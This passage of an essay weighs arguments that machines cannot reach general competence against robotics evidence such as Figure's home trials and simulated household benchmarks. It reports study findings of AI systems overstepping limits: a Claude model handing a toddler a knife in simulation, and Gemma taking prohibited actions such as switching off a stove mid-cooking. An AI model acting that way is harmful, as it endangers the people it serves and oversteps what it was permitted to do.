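*A²-VLA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that revises its ideas about tools. In one case, it had to lift a ring with an unfamiliar hooked tool. The part of the tool it first chose missed the ring. In simulated tests, its second choice failed to enter the ring, and its third let the ring slide off because the hook tilted forward. The agent then kept the hook nearly level, and the ring stayed on. Over three tasks with unfamiliar tools, this method succeeded in 86.1% of simulated trials. On real robots, it raised the success rate by 30.7 percentage points over the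 control model it was built on.

Roli and colleagues could answer that finding a use doesn't count as a discovery if the use was implicit in the program. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) makes a similar argument about an imaginary car factory, where robots find that a part is missing and make a substitute out of other parts. Calderonio denies that the robots decided to adapt, because they only executed a program that allowed for adapting. By this reasoning, nothing a machine does could count against the argument. The argument would also no longer be about competence, since the factory still produces a working car.

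Roli and colleagues also defend premise 3 by arguing that an algorithm can't want anything and so can't tell what is relevant. They think that only things that make and maintain themselves have goals, a view close to the enactive account of agency. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, develops the same contrast between such things and algorithms. Agents do still rely heavily on goals that people give them, as Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) found in a survey, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*. But a robot told to open a coconut has a standard of relevance, which is whether something helps to open it.

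*How Organisms Come to Know the World* also argues that an AI agent's actions don't arise from any history of its own internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that a language model's weights are such a history, because training produced them.

### Systems that nobody can model

In a 2022 book, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued that AGI is mathematically impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning in numbered steps. The main ones are:

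1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Nobody can make a mathematical model that accurately predicts a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which would take such a model.
4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) focus more on the environment. A machine that learns from examples can be relied on to do well in later situations only if those situations resemble the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that real environments are *non-ergodic*, so this resemblance is not guaranteed. A process is non-ergodic if the average over one long history can differ from the average over all possible histories.

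They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a bet, your money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the expected amount grows by 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies your money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,150 because a few players win enormous amounts, while someone with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents.

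This bet is non-ergodic, but a program can handle it easily. A player who stakes only a quarter of her money each time multiplies her total by 1.125 when she wins and by 0.9 when she loses. Fifty wins and fifty losses turn $100 into about $186. Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems are much less regular than this example. They are right, but the difficulty then is that nobody knows the rules or that the rules keep changing, and non-ergodicity alone doesn't cause either problem.

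The third premise is the weak point in the older argument. Rapaport explains that emulating a brain means going through the same steps, whereas most AI researchers would be satisfied with comparable results. Human-level intelligence also covers a wide range of ability, and a machine only has to fall within that range. Rapaport adds that the second premise rests on the kinds of mathematics we know, and nobody has proved that no others are possible. Smith answers, in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), that overcoming the barrier would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus.

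People cope with their environments without an accurate model of them, contrary to the newer argument's assumption that coping requires one. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare a computer's partial copy of the mind to a weather forecast, which copies only part of the weather. But a forecast is still good enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, an office assistant that checks the current refund rule doesn't have to predict when the rule will change.

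It is true that success in training doesn't guarantee success later. Nor does a career in one company guarantee success in the next.

In 2022, the two critics predicted that nobody could engineer a machine to rival the cognitive performance of a crow. Computers are far ahead of crows at mathematics, but robots are still poor at the kind of improvising crows do when they drop stones into water to raise its level. So the prediction has failed for some kinds of thinking but remains open for others.

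In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith predicted that tests with hidden, constantly renewed material would show that machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training. Models' rapid progress on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 counts against that prediction, though the games are far more regular than a home or an office.

They also argue that many high scores reflect flawed or leaked tests, and give SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, as one example. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. However, some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. The audit also found that models could reproduce some published solutions from memory, which supports their claim about leaked tests.

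### Being in the world

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1970s that much human knowledge is tacit, so programmers can't put it into words and write it into a program. For example, a cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars to the left. Few cyclists could tell you this, and knowing the physics wouldn't make them ride better. Dreyfus thought that computers couldn't acquire intelligence at all, because they have no body, childhood or culture.

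Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, defends this conclusion and adds the premise that one has to intervene in the world to find out what causes what. He argues that computers can't intervene because they "are not in the world", so they lack both the tacit and the causal knowledge that general intelligence requires.

The premise about causes is false as a claim about all computers. A coding agent that changes a line and reruns a test has intervened, and so has a robot that pushes a cup. Even a system that couldn't do either could learn from other people's interventions, as in the example of the hospital's coin tosses. Fjelland himself describes one such intervention, by the physician John Snow, who studied cholera in London around 1850. Households supplied by one water company had 315 deaths per 10,000, while those supplied by another had 37. Snow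 suspected the water and sealed a pump, and the epidemic ended.

Tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle than it was in the 1970s, because a neural network can learn from examples a skill that nobody has put into words. Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo did this for Go, but thinks the approach works only in idealised worlds like a board game.

Being in the world could mean affecting things and being affected by them, in which case a robot in a kitchen is in the world. It could also mean having grown up among people, in which case no computer is, but then we need to know what this would prevent a computer from doing. Fjelland suggests an example. He asked a chatbot called Mitsuku whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. It answered correctly and called the question dumb, but couldn't explain why, which he says any child could do. Today's leading language models, which haven't had a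 childhood either, have no difficulty with this.

Fjelland also retells Theodore Roszak's story about a skilled psychiatrist whose patients all keep getting worse because the office is in Buchenwald and they are prisoners there. He is right that we would learn nothing useful from the patients' brain chemistry. But their imprisonment in Buchenwald can be stated in one short sentence, which a system that works only with text can read.

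A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. Living in a body may teach people things that text conveys badly, so systems that learned mostly from text will misjudge physical situations. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models almost always behaved well when the situations were described in words, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they had to control a simulated robot in the same situations. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed these situations to expose failures, so we can't infer how often a robot would do this in a real home. But we would expect this gap between words and action if the modest version were true.

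### Robots in unfamiliar homes

If computers can't cope with surroundings that their makers didn't specify, robots should do very badly in strangers' homes. In September 2026, the robotics company Figure rented thirty homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoid robots running its new model, Helix 2.5, to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* ("Figure Rented 30 Homes and Tested Its Robots on Housework"), Figure had collected no data in these homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were not in the data used to teach the chores. A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole task, which for tidying meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, and it failed if a person had to step in for safety.

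The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) ("Robots Enter 30 Unfamiliar Homes and Get Straight to Work"). These successes are hard to reconcile with the view that a program can handle only what its makers foresaw. But if each chore had a 56% chance of success and the results were independent, a robot would complete all three chores in a given home less than one time in five.

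The test was only partly open. Figure had trained the robots to do these three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were new. The test doesn't show what a robot would do if it found water leaking under the bed.

The test also bears on Dreyfus's argument. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that a version of the model trained without Figure's large collection of data on human behaviour succeeded only 9% of the time, though both versions had the same training on the chores. How to fold a towel is tacit knowledge, since it is hard to explain in words, yet the robots benefited greatly from records of people moving and handling things. From these records they learned some of what people learn by having bodies, without growing up as people do.

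We would learn much less from a demonstration in a single place. In June 2026, Shen and Du reported in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* that a household robot had served breakfast in under eight minutes, but this was in a model apartment.

*HomeLoop* (2026) shows how misleading results from a single home can be, though its homes are simulated. Gemma, a language model from Google, succeeded in 73 of 174 combinations of home and task across ten homes (42.0%), compared with 60.3% on the matching tasks in the test's main house. Gemma also took prohibited actions in 15 of the runs in the other homes, but in none in the main house. It switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes where that situation came up.

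But agents don't always do worse on new kinds of tasks. *OpenRUA* (2026) tested agents that write a program to control a simulated robot and revise it as they go. They succeeded in 26.3% of complex household tasks when the benchmark's training data included that kind of task, and in 28.1% when it didn't. The agents didn't rely on movements learned from demonstrations, so it mattered little whether the training data covered a task. Their main problem was a low success rate on both kinds.

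Robots are therefore far from reliable in open settings, and some of their mistakes would be dangerous. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a household robot should stay safe in unfamiliar situations even when it can't finish its task. This is sensible, and it doesn't assume robots will never improve.

### What would support the argument

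More failures like these wouldn't show that success is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith similarly accept that a flawed benchmark for an ability doesn't show that the ability is missing. Stalled progress would be stronger evidence. Figure found that its robots improved predictably as it added data on human behaviour. If that improvement levelled off far below what people can do, and better models, sensors and practice made no difference, the critics would have a strong case.

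In the *OpenRUA* tests, giving an agent more computing time helped only up to a point, but that point was higher for some models than for others. A limit on computers in general would be the same for every model, so this one looks more like a limit of the particular models.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument would gain support if machines' performance kept collapsing whenever conditions differed from those in their training, while people coped in the same conditions. To support Fjelland's argument, someone would have to find a skill that machines couldn't learn even with senses, practice and feedback as good as a person's.

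To test the affordance argument, researchers could give robots and young children the same ordinary objects and a problem that requires using one of them in an unusual way. If the children kept solving such problems and the robots never did better than chance, Roli and colleagues would have good evidence for their view. The problems would have to be new, because the engine block and the coconut have been discussed in print since 2022 and a language model may well have been trained on those discussions.
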